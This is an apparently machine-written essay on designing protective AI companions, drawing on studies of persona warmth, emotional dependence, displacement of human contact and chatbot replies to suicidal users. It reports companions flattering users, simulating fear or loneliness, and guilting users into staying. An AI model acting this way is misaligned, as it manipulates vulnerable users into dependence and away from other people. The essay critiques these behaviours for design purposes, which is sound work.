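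The published results are odds ratios, which must first be converted into risks. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 21% means odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying the comparison group's odds by the odds ratio gives the exposed group's odds, and dividing those odds by 1 plus themselves gives the exposed group's risk. The comparison rates in the table were estimated from the published odds ratios and numbers needed to harm, and are roughly the rates at which the two agree.

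| | Warm versus cold | Warm and emotional versus cold and political |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Risk in comparison group | 21% | 18% |
| Odds in comparison group | 0.266 | 0.220 |
| Odds in exposed group | 0.340 | 0.373 |
| Risk in exposed group | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Difference in risk | 4.4 points | 9.2 points |
| Number needed to harm | 23 | 11 |
| Additional cases per 100,000 users | about 4,300 | about 9,100 |

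Of 100,000 people, about 21,000 would show the profile if they used a cold version, and about 4,300 more would if they used a warm one. The figure of 9,100 compares intimate talk with a warm model to policy debates with a cold one. A protective companion has to discuss feelings whatever its tone, so a maker choosing only the tone should use the figure of 4,300.

The smaller figure is also less certain. If warmth made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the expected direction about one time in 40, or one time in 20 counting gaps in either direction. For the larger figure, chance would do so one time in 500. Both figures also depend on 100,000 customers resembling a cross-section of British adults who chat for a few minutes a day.

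### Does protection need a friend?

Protection depends on people confiding in the companion, and in the trial warmth made them only slightly more comfortable doing so. Relationship-seeking raised comfort with self-disclosure by 2.5 points but separation distress by about 6, and it did not measurably raise helpfulness. People were fairly comfortable confiding in every version, with an average score of 68 out of 100.

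The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed emotional subjects were 6.7 points more comfortable disclosing than people who debated policy, and the gap more than doubled over the month. A maker who wants to know about Martin's drinking may learn more if the companion asks about his evenings than if it professes affection. But emotional conversations also raised reliance by 8.6 points, so these questions may make Martin rely more on the companion.

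Protection may still depend on the friendly persona. The survey measured how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts, but not what they shared. No one yet knows whether people tell a warm companion about suicidal thoughts that they would keep from a plain one. Warmth could also matter far more to a few people than the average gain of 2.5 points suggests, and they may be the ones who most need protection.

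Warmth can also make a companion worse at protecting people. As Kirk and colleagues steered the model towards relationship-seeking, its score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Those values go beyond the range in the main trial, but the trend is worrying because the companion has to disagree with Martin if he insists that the caller who asked about his savings was genuine.

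Memory looks less risky than the example of Martin suggested. Participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but over four weeks memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, and little effect on most other measures. Memory made the model seem more like a friend by 3 points, while relationship-seeking did so by 14. On this evidence, a maker can keep the memory that a protective companion needs while making its persona less relationship-seeking. People might still become attached after confiding in a companion with memory for six months, even if they did not after four weeks.

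A warm persona can also give a false impression of memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalised. A man living alone might assume that such a companion would notice he was eating less each week, even though it kept no record of his meals.

### Voice, heavy use and loneliness

A second four-week trial tested different features. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. OpenAI, which worked on the study with the MIT Media Lab, describes it as pre-registered. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or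 problematic use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and although they adjusted for starting scores, a bad month could have led someone both to chat more and to feel lonelier at the end. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the heavier users may have had little in common with someone who talks to a companion for hours every night.

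The two trials' results are compatible. Fang and colleagues changed how the chatbot sounded and what people discussed, while Kirk and colleagues changed what the model claimed about itself and its bond with the user. Fang and colleagues' trial also had fewer participants, with roughly 110 in each of nine combinations of voice and topic, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Companion makers who expect a lifelike voice to help people open up may be wrong. In Fang and colleagues' conversation logs, people disclosed more by text than by voice, possibly because typing is more private, and they expressed no more feelings to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. Automated classifiers also flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% of text messages.

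People who trusted the chatbot more, saw it more as a friend, or had used companion apps before tended to be more dependent on it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions chatted with a generic bot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Makers therefore can't assume that removing the persona will stop experienced users from turning a chatbot into a companion.

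Loneliness may add to the risk of dependence. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China recruited through online communities of companion users. They asked how far the companion met users' psychological needs to feel free, connected and capable. Users were more dependent on the companion when it met these needs more fully, and this link was stronger among lonelier users. An increase of one standard deviation in satisfied needs was associated with an increase in dependence of 0.23 standard deviations at low loneliness and 0.41 at high loneliness.

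The survey does not fully support the paper's title. Loneliness by itself did not predict dependence once the researchers accounted for the other measures. Among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, the extra effect of loneliness was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but it was large among the 83 who used other products. The questionnaires also overlap, because feeling that the companion "really understands me" counted towards dependence and feeling a connection counted towards satisfied needs. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot rule out that dependence made some people lonelier.

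Liu and colleagues argue that safeguards should not deny companionship to lonely users, and excluding them would defeat the purpose of a protective companion. The sensible precaution is to set the persona with these users in mind, since they may have few other people to meet the same needs.

### When the companion seems to need the user

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, explains the strength of these bonds with attachment theory, which began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers. Attachment has four markers: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore. De Freitas finds signs of all four among companion users, though the evidence is weakest for the last. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family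 member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine qualities that other attachments offer only in part. A companion can seem empathetic and uncritical at any hour, whereas a celebrity doesn't reply, a pet can't put its sympathy into words, and a friend isn't always available.

The more original part of the argument is that people want to comfort others who seem upset, as well as to be comforted when they are upset themselves. A companion that writes that it is lonely appeals to this desire to comfort others. A user who cuts back then loses a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone. Some companion apps exploit this to keep users from leaving a conversation.

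De Freitas predicts from this that feeling responsible for the companion will lead people to withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for the comfort they get from it. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is right, a companion's claim to have needs would be more dangerous than a joke or a kind word. Kirk and colleagues could not test this distinction because they varied all of these together.

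*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to examine such features one at a time, tracing each trait back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. The causes include training that maximises engagement, commercial pressure, examples of the trait in training data, and a wish to make the character believable. Another is designing for what users want now at the expense of what they want for themselves, like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. The harms include reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships and deception.

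They count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because a companion could get Martin through his bad nights and still count as harmful if a better version would have done so without making him feel guilty about going to bed.

A companion with high attachment anxiety sends worried messages when the user is away, or responds badly when he mentions a date. The developer may not have intended this, because the model can learn this behaviour from stories about jealous lovers, and training for engagement can then reinforce it. The user starts going home early to reassure the companion, sees his friends less and loses some control over how he spends his evenings.

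A related trait is the tendency to make users protective by showing fear, suffering or need. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to leave a small humanoid robot on if it fearfully objected to being switched off. Many said they did so out of compassion. In a protective companion, this trait can lead the user to protect the companion instead. A woman who believes that her companion worries about her might hide a bad week from it to spare its feelings, and it would then miss the kind of trouble it is meant to notice.

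Knox and colleagues advise making companions secure and undemanding. A companion should respond supportively when the user is busy or mentions other people, and disagree gently when it has reason to. It should avoid expressing fear or suffering unless this serves a clear purpose, as it might in a robot pet designed for someone to look after. The researchers also worry that if a companion stays friendly whatever the user does, even when it corrects mistakes, the user may lose patience with ordinary friction between people.

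A protective companion can't adopt all of this advice unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggest temporary timeouts for abusive users, but people in a crisis are often angry, and a timeout could shut them out when they most need support. One of their suggested replies to a user who is seeing friends begins "It gives me calm to know", which has the companion claim a feeling to sound undemanding, when "Have a good evening" would be enough. The framework is also a set of hypotheses, since the researchers included traits they found plausibly harmful and drew on science fiction as well as real incidents.

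### Would a plainer companion drive people away?

The main objection to this restraint is that a companion can't protect people who stop using it. People at risk may already be tired of scripted helplines. Kirk and colleagues' results give this objection some support. The colder versions trailed by 11 points in the first session, which is when a new user decides whether to come back. Dropout rates were similar across versions, but the researchers were paying participants to stay. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye felt more negative about the model afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

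Part of the answer is that people grew to like the colder versions, found them as helpful as the warm ones and were nearly as comfortable confiding in them. The negative goodbyes were concentrated at λ = −1, so they are a reason to avoid that extreme but little reason to avoid a mild reduction in warmth.

Another problem with the objection is that warmth has several parts, which designers can adjust separately. A companion can pay close attention to the user without claiming an inner life of its own. De Freitas recommends keeping constant availability, validation and empathic replies while removing simulated distress and appeals to guilt. If Martin has had a bad night, the companion might write, "Last night sounded hard. Did you get any sleep?" This shows attention and gets useful information. Writing "I was so worried about you" would put pressure on him to look after the companion as well.

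Users may respond differently to a companion's attention to their feelings than to its claims about its own. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who felt that the chatbot recognised their feelings and showed concern spent more time with other people by the end, while people who felt that it shared their feelings were more dependent. These were small correlations from an exploratory analysis, and no trial has yet separated the effects of attention from those of claimed feelings. A companion's claimed feelings may account for some of the comfort that people get.

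Another option is to let users choose the tone, as some large providers already do. This respects their autonomy, but someone who chooses on the first day is judging by first impressions, and the training data has the same weakness. An attentive companion that claims no feelings is a better default, with a reminder after a month that users can change the setting.

A maker could test that default before launch by randomly assigning volunteers to one of three versions: a plain assistant, an attentive companion that claims no feelings, and a full friend. The test should run for longer than Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, because much of the rise in separation distress came in that trial's last week. The maker should pay volunteers only for answering surveys, so that they are free to stop using the companion. It would record who keeps using the companion, whether they mention agreed warning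 signs such as heavy drinking, whether they act on its warnings, and whether they want it more while enjoying it less.

If the full friend does no better than the attentive companion on the first three measures, the maker should drop the claimed feelings. The decision is harder if the friend keeps people who would otherwise have left. Suppose that, among 100,000 users, the friend leads 500 more people to mention that they are in danger, but 4,300 more people show the dependency profile. Many of the 4,300 may have a mild problem, while some of the 500 may be at risk of dying. A maker could reasonably choose the friend for a service aimed at people in crisis and reject it for one aimed at ordinary loneliness, where few users are in such danger.

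## Keeping the user's contact with other people

A companion can take the place of other people even if its tone is well judged. Most research on emotional support from chatbots looks only at the user and the chatbot. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) notes that less research examines how this support fits into people's existing relationships. Designers need to know what, if anything, companions displace and how to prevent it.

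### Time, disclosure and requests for help

Time is the easiest of these to measure. If Martin spends an evening talking to his companion, he isn't spending it with a neighbour.

Users can start confiding in the companion instead of other people, even if they spend as much time with those people as before. Martin can have lunch with his sister every Sunday without confiding in her, and a survey that counted only his hours in company would miss this. When a companion has a protective role, this is probably the most dangerous loss for the user, because relatives can't act on problems they don't know about.

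Requests for help are easy to overlook as a form of contact with other people because they may not involve feelings. If Martin asks the companion how to bleed a radiator, he gets a good answer in seconds. The man next door would have taken longer, but he might have stayed for tea and noticed that Martin had lost weight.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbot use makes people lonelier by reducing their contact with other people.

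The supplement hypothesis, which is more favourable to companions, holds that they fill gaps that other people leave and take nothing away. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named a specific gap in their relationships that the companion filled, and ChatGPT users valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. Such accounts are good evidence of why people use companions but weaker evidence about displacement, because people may not notice that they are calling others less often.

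According to the social compensation hypothesis, people turn to chatbots because they already have few contacts, so the loneliness comes before the chatbot use, which may do no harm.

All three could be true of different users, or of one user at different times. Martin may have started using a companion because he was isolated, found that it met a real need, and later stopped ringing his sister.

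Taking AI away from people who already use it helps to distinguish between these explanations. If AI displaces contact, users should see other people more after losing access. If it only supplements contact, or if isolated people use it more, the amount of contact should stay roughly the same.

### Two weeks without AI

Dora Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* in the summer of 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days. The other 319 gave them up for one day, so that both groups made some sacrifice and had similar expectations. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected any messages participants sent from their ChatGPT accounts.

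Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 of a standard deviation) and more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over time. The average difference in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, but it also grew over the two weeks. Participants worked about as many hours as before, and their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

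These participants had mostly not been using AI for company. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used any AI for social purposes, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Displacement is therefore not limited to AI companions. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, about 8% wrote that they had turned to other people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and another 42% had noticed little or no change.

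A plain persona won't by itself stop a companion from displacing human contact, because a companion that also finds recipes, fills in forms and compares washing machines removes many small reasons to talk to other people.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Everyone was free to use AI again, but the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 of a standard deviation. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though these differences had not been significant when the abstinence ended. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept up habits they had formed with other people, but the experiment can't confirm that.

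The experiment gives the strongest evidence of displacement among these studies because it chose at random who went without AI. However, participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. Also, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did, probably because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group could earn only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the experiment exaggerates the benefit. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

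They also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have kept out the most dependent users. Taking a work assistant away from people who can ask colleagues and relatives is very different from taking a night-time companion away from a man who lives alone. He might contact his sister more, or he might just have a worse night.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. They measured how large a part the chatbot played in users' daily lives ("interaction intensity"), how much people used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

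People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship a year later. This fits with some users drifting into a relationship they did not originally seek. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The researchers estimated how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being ran through contact in person by multiplying two associations. A user whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others. An extra standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 of a standard deviation more well-being. The indirect effect is the product:

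−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

So someone who uses a companion one standard deviation more intensively than average would have well-being about 0.024 of a standard deviation lower through reduced contact with other people. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about a quarter of a point.

Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' estimates attribute less than a third of the link between intensive chatbot use and lower well-being to reduced in-person contact, which doesn't support their claim that reduced contact mainly explained the link. After they accounted for contact, intensive use was still associated with well-being 0.06 of a standard deviation lower, more than twice the indirect effect through reduced contact. This remaining association was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

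The direction of cause is uncertain too. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the chatbot use and well-being in this calculation, so they can't show that anyone's contact fell. A man whose walking group folded in the spring might turn to Character.AI in the summer to fill his evenings. He would appear in the data as an intensive user with little contact and low well-being, just as he would if the chatbot had kept him away from the group. Multiplying the two associations gives −0.024 in either case.

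Attrition adds to the doubt, as about 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If heavy users who were doing well dropped out most often, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers used data from the first survey to correct for attrition statistically, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from factors they did not measure.

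### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness tends to come before or after social use of chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), the year-long study from Elizabeth Dunn's laboratory, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

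People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, which is consistent with social compensation. Increased use also predicted greater isolation four months after that, which is consistent with displacement. But this second result appeared only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

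In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says this makes sense because a few months of chatbot use should affect how isolated people feel before it affects their more settled view of themselves. That may be right, but a result that depends on the choice of questionnaire is also more likely to be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

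An earlier one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users supports part of the compensation hypothesis. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. Social circle size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform together explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason.

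People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship also had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. If the chatbot made up for a small social circle, having few friends should have affected these users' well-being less, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. From a single survey, they could not tell whether using the chatbot for companionship had lowered anyone's well-being. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a possible vicious circle in which isolated people turn to AI companions, see even less of others and become lonelier. Folk and Dunn's results on isolation fit that account, but nobody has followed a group of users closely enough to observe this.

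### Preferences can change before behaviour does

A single conversation with an AI can change whom people would choose to talk to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their answer, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had originally wanted to talk to a person.

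The alternative in these experiments was a stranger, and people answered immediately after the chat. A longer study partly addresses both limitations. Shi and colleagues analysed preferences in the four-week ChatGPT trial of 981 people described in the previous section. Participants could choose AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues, and the question did not specify that the human was a stranger. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

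The change depended on what people had discussed. The share who said they would choose a human fell by about 10 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics, compared with 1.5 points among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of this difference. Yet after a month, the same trial had found no significant effect of topic on how much time people spent with others. Nobody knows whether an effect would appear after a year.

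Flattery may speed up the displacement of human support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most had twelve sessions discussing personal dilemmas with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had none. By the end, people with the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

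In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral AI and then imagine raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the affirming AI, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and they felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough. The effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and the researchers did not check whether anyone later confided less in a friend. But people who feel they have discussed a problem enough have less reason to raise it with friends or family, so they could start to confide less even while spending as much time together.

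In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants who talked to a stranger found human listeners about one standard deviation less judgemental than they had expected. Among people who had first chosen AI, those who got a person instead were more likely to choose a person next time than those who got the AI. One ordinary conversation can therefore move preferences towards people as well as away from them. However, participants who had wanted a human received less emotional support than they had hoped for.

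### Designs that lead back to people

Bridging design uses the companion to lead the user towards human relationships and services. Of the options considered here, rehearsing a hard conversation has the best evidence. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn tested it in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and half used AI for an unrelated task. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's positive tone did not leave them disappointed by the real conversation, even when the other person responded differently. Dunn thinks the main benefit is working out how to begin.

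The result shows that talking to an AI about another person need not replace talking to that person. The comparison group did not rehearse, so the result doesn't establish that AI is better for rehearsal than a notebook or a patient friend.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people felt they had talked enough after discussing a problem with an affirming AI. The difference is probably due to the purpose of the conversations. People seeking advice got agreement, which can make a problem feel settled, whereas people rehearsing were preparing for something they still had to do. If Martin complains that his sister was rude on the phone, a companion that tells him he was right gives him little reason to ring her back. It would do better to help him find an opening sentence and ask when he plans to call.

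*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes a more detailed design for a rehearsal feature. The companion offers role-play when a user hesitates over a social situation, such as approaching a possible friend at lunch. A label and a visible exit button mark the role-play as fiction, and the character looks different from the companion so that the user is less likely to become attached to the character. Afterwards, the companion asks the user what they learned, what was difficult and how they might use what they learned with a real person. The researchers based the design on psychological theory and on Reddit posts by people who had lost AI companions, but have not tested whether it works.

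The companion could also ask about the people in the user's life. When Martin mentions a hospital letter, it might ask who else knows about it. No trial here has tested such questions, and the month-long ChatGPT data give some reason for caution. Shi and colleagues examined thirteen behaviours in the conversations. Twelve, including validation of feelings, expressions of affection and personal questions by the AI, were associated with a stronger preference for AI and a weaker one for humans. The AI's requests for personal information predicted neither. These correlations don't show that the behaviours caused the shift. Even offering support resources was associated with a shift towards AI, perhaps because people with more problems both received more resources and relied on the chatbot more. A maker should still check whether asking about other people leads users back to them or only prolongs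 the conversation with the companion.

Shi and colleagues also suggest that an AI could encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes a monthly review of kind or brave things the user has done, followed by a suggestion to contact an old friend and a box for writing the message. Neither team tested these prompts. General advice to contact someone may achieve little. In the crisis survey by Ajmani and colleagues, nobody rang a helpline, however often the chatbot recommended one. A specific suggestion at a useful moment has a better chance of working. For example, the AI could remind Martin on Sunday morning that he meant to tell his sister about the letter.

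If the companion writes everything Martin sends, his sister is partly corresponding with software and he gets no practice at writing to her himself. The companion could suggest a first line and leave the rest to him. Contacting his sister directly on his behalf would be a different kind of intervention, which needs its own rules about consent and danger.

Some designs bring other people into the conversation. Zhang and colleagues propose letting a companion join partners, relatives or friends to help them talk, share activities or support each other. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions could help users feel they belong in human groups. Researchers have begun to explore shared use. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), for example, concerns a chatbot that mediates when partners confide in each other. But couples already have each other, so success with them would be weak evidence that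 the approach helps someone living alone. A protective companion would also need to keep private and shared conversations separate, because Martin would stop confiding in it if it mentioned his drinking in front of his sister.

The Stanford researchers who ran the Character.AI surveys have raised the possibility of usage limits. The two-week experiment didn't test such limits, because it removed every AI assistant and paid people to go without, whereas a limit might close one app after an hour. The benefit of going without was larger for people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI. A daily cap may therefore target the wrong thing if the benefit depends on how many habits AI has replaced over the years.

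A strict cap would also need an exemption for bad nights, and Martin might learn from it that sounding worse keeps the conversation going. A voluntary limit on ordinary chat, which he sets in the daytime and can override, is less risky. It might be too weak to change anything, which is a reason to test it before relying on it.

The companion can simply answer practical questions. Refusing to tell Martin how to bleed a radiator so that he has to meet his neighbour would be manipulative, and he could look it up elsewhere. If he has mentioned that the neighbour is handy and friendly, the companion might add that Martin could ask the neighbour to take a look.

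To test any of these designs, a maker should randomly assign some volunteers to a version without the feature and ask everyone each month whom they have seen, whom they have told about their main worry and whom they have asked for help. These questions cover the three kinds of displacement separately. How often users tap on a prompt doesn't show whether the design works. One sign of failure is a user who rehearses the same call to his sister every week but never makes it, because the rehearsal has become another way to avoid talking to her.

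### Users who have nobody to contact

All of this assumes the user has someone to ring. For a widow whose friends have died, a cheerful suggestion to get in touch with an old friend is useless and may be cruel. She may also lose trust in the companion, because a user who feels nagged can stop mentioning loneliness or falsely claim to have rung someone. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), one Replika user described trying to put human connection first, but said "it never really works" and that they ended up in bed alone, chatting with Replika.

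Supporters of bridging design recognise this problem. *"Death" of a Chatbot* concedes that some users may have no human relationships to move towards and that others may prefer AI relationships. Dunn says nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. On that view, a maker has no reason to limit an isolated person's conversations while nothing better is available.

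A more considerate design would first ask whether there is anyone the user would like to see more of. It would accept "nobody" as an answer and remember it, so a widow doesn't have to explain her losses every month. It would also ask before suggesting a particular relative, since some people are alone because they left someone who hurt them.

If a user has no friends to contact, the companion needs to suggest other kinds of contact. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even brief exchanges with strangers improved people's mood and sense of belonging. The user could start by buying bread at a staffed counter. Joining a weekly group with a fixed time takes more effort but doesn't require an invitation. A company or health service could also pair willing users with each other, as Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues paired first-year students. It would have to screen and support them, and lonely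 older people may not take to one another as those students did.

Users must also be free to refuse these suggestions. If the widow turns down a lunch club, the companion should stay just as attentive and ask whether it may raise the subject again. If she agrees, it can return in a month with one concrete possibility, such as a volunteer who is free for an hour on Thursdays. Someone has to recruit that volunteer, and if the company hasn't arranged for this, raising the subject again will only remind her that she is alone.

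## Deciding when to step in and whom to tell

A user can turn down a companion's suggestion to join a lunch club without giving a reason. The maker's decision is harder when a user writes about wanting to die and refuses help. The user could die if the maker respects that refusal, but overriding it could lead them to hide suicidal thoughts the next time they have them.

### Soft and hard paternalism

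Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Soft paternalism is interfering when the person's choice may not be free or informed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides a competent person's informed choice. If the man learned that the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross, continuing to hold him back would be hard paternalism.

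The case for stepping in during a suicidal crisis usually rests on soft paternalism. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which acute distress made people less able to take in new information and more likely to jump to conclusions. Someone in that state may reject help they would want a day later. But a distressed person may still be competent to refuse help. A woman who won't ring a crisis line because her last call went badly, for example, has a reason. If a companion treats every refusal as proof that the user can't think clearly, it can justify overriding any user who refuses help.

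Outside emergencies, the argument for overriding a user is much weaker. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should owe users a fiduciary duty, which means putting their interests first, as a solicitor must for a client. It concludes that even a fiduciary, if asked for advice on the best vape, should give it and leave the moral judgement to the user. By the same reasoning, a companion may tell Martin that he has mentioned drinking on five nights this week, but it shouldn't report him to his sister.

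*Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who should define a person's flourishing when an AI's assessment conflicts with what that person wants. There is no agreed answer, so makers have good reason to let an AI companion override a person's wishes only when there is immediate danger to life.

### From listening to calling an ambulance

A companion has five main ways to respond to possible danger. Each gives the user less control than the one before.

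| Response | When it fits | Who finds out | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | Sadness or grief with no sign of danger | Nobody | A missed warning |
| Ask directly | A hint, such as "I can't see the point" | Nobody | An awkward moment |
| Offer a referral | The user confirms thoughts of suicide | Nobody, unless the user makes contact | The user feels brushed off |
| Alert a chosen person | Serious danger, and the user isn't getting help | Someone the user has named | A frightened relative, and a user who confides less |
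| Call emergency services | Immediate danger to life | Strangers, possibly police | An unwanted visit or a forced hospital stay |

A companion doesn't have to go through these in order. If Martin falls and doesn't answer, a device can call an ambulance at once without overriding any choice of his.

According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, a guide for friends and relatives, research shows that asking someone about suicide doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. People often avoid asking because they fear planting the idea. The guide suggests following up by asking whether the person is thinking of acting today or soon, and what could help them feel safe. An AI companion needs the same answers to choose its next step.

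When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, chatbots now almost always recommend outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. In its first reply, the chatbot recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations and also asked about the user's safety in about 73%.

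The chatbots differed widely once the user refused outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. But persistence alone isn't a good measure of care. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

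Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The scripted user never softened or explained their refusals, as a real person might, and the researchers tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add. Not asking is still a serious omission, because people avoid help for different reasons, some of them practical.

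*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI was to avoid burdening or worrying another person (62%). About a fifth (21%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them feared being hospitalized because there was nobody else to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A hotline number doesn't solve that problem, but a companion that asked about it could help the carer work out who might sit with him.

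In the same survey, nearly everyone whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support approved of the suggestion, but such suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about double the odds of contacting a trusted person. Chatbots may have made that suggestion more often to people who had already mentioned a friend, so it may not have caused the contact. Even so, a chatbot can easily suggest contacting a friend as well as a hotline.

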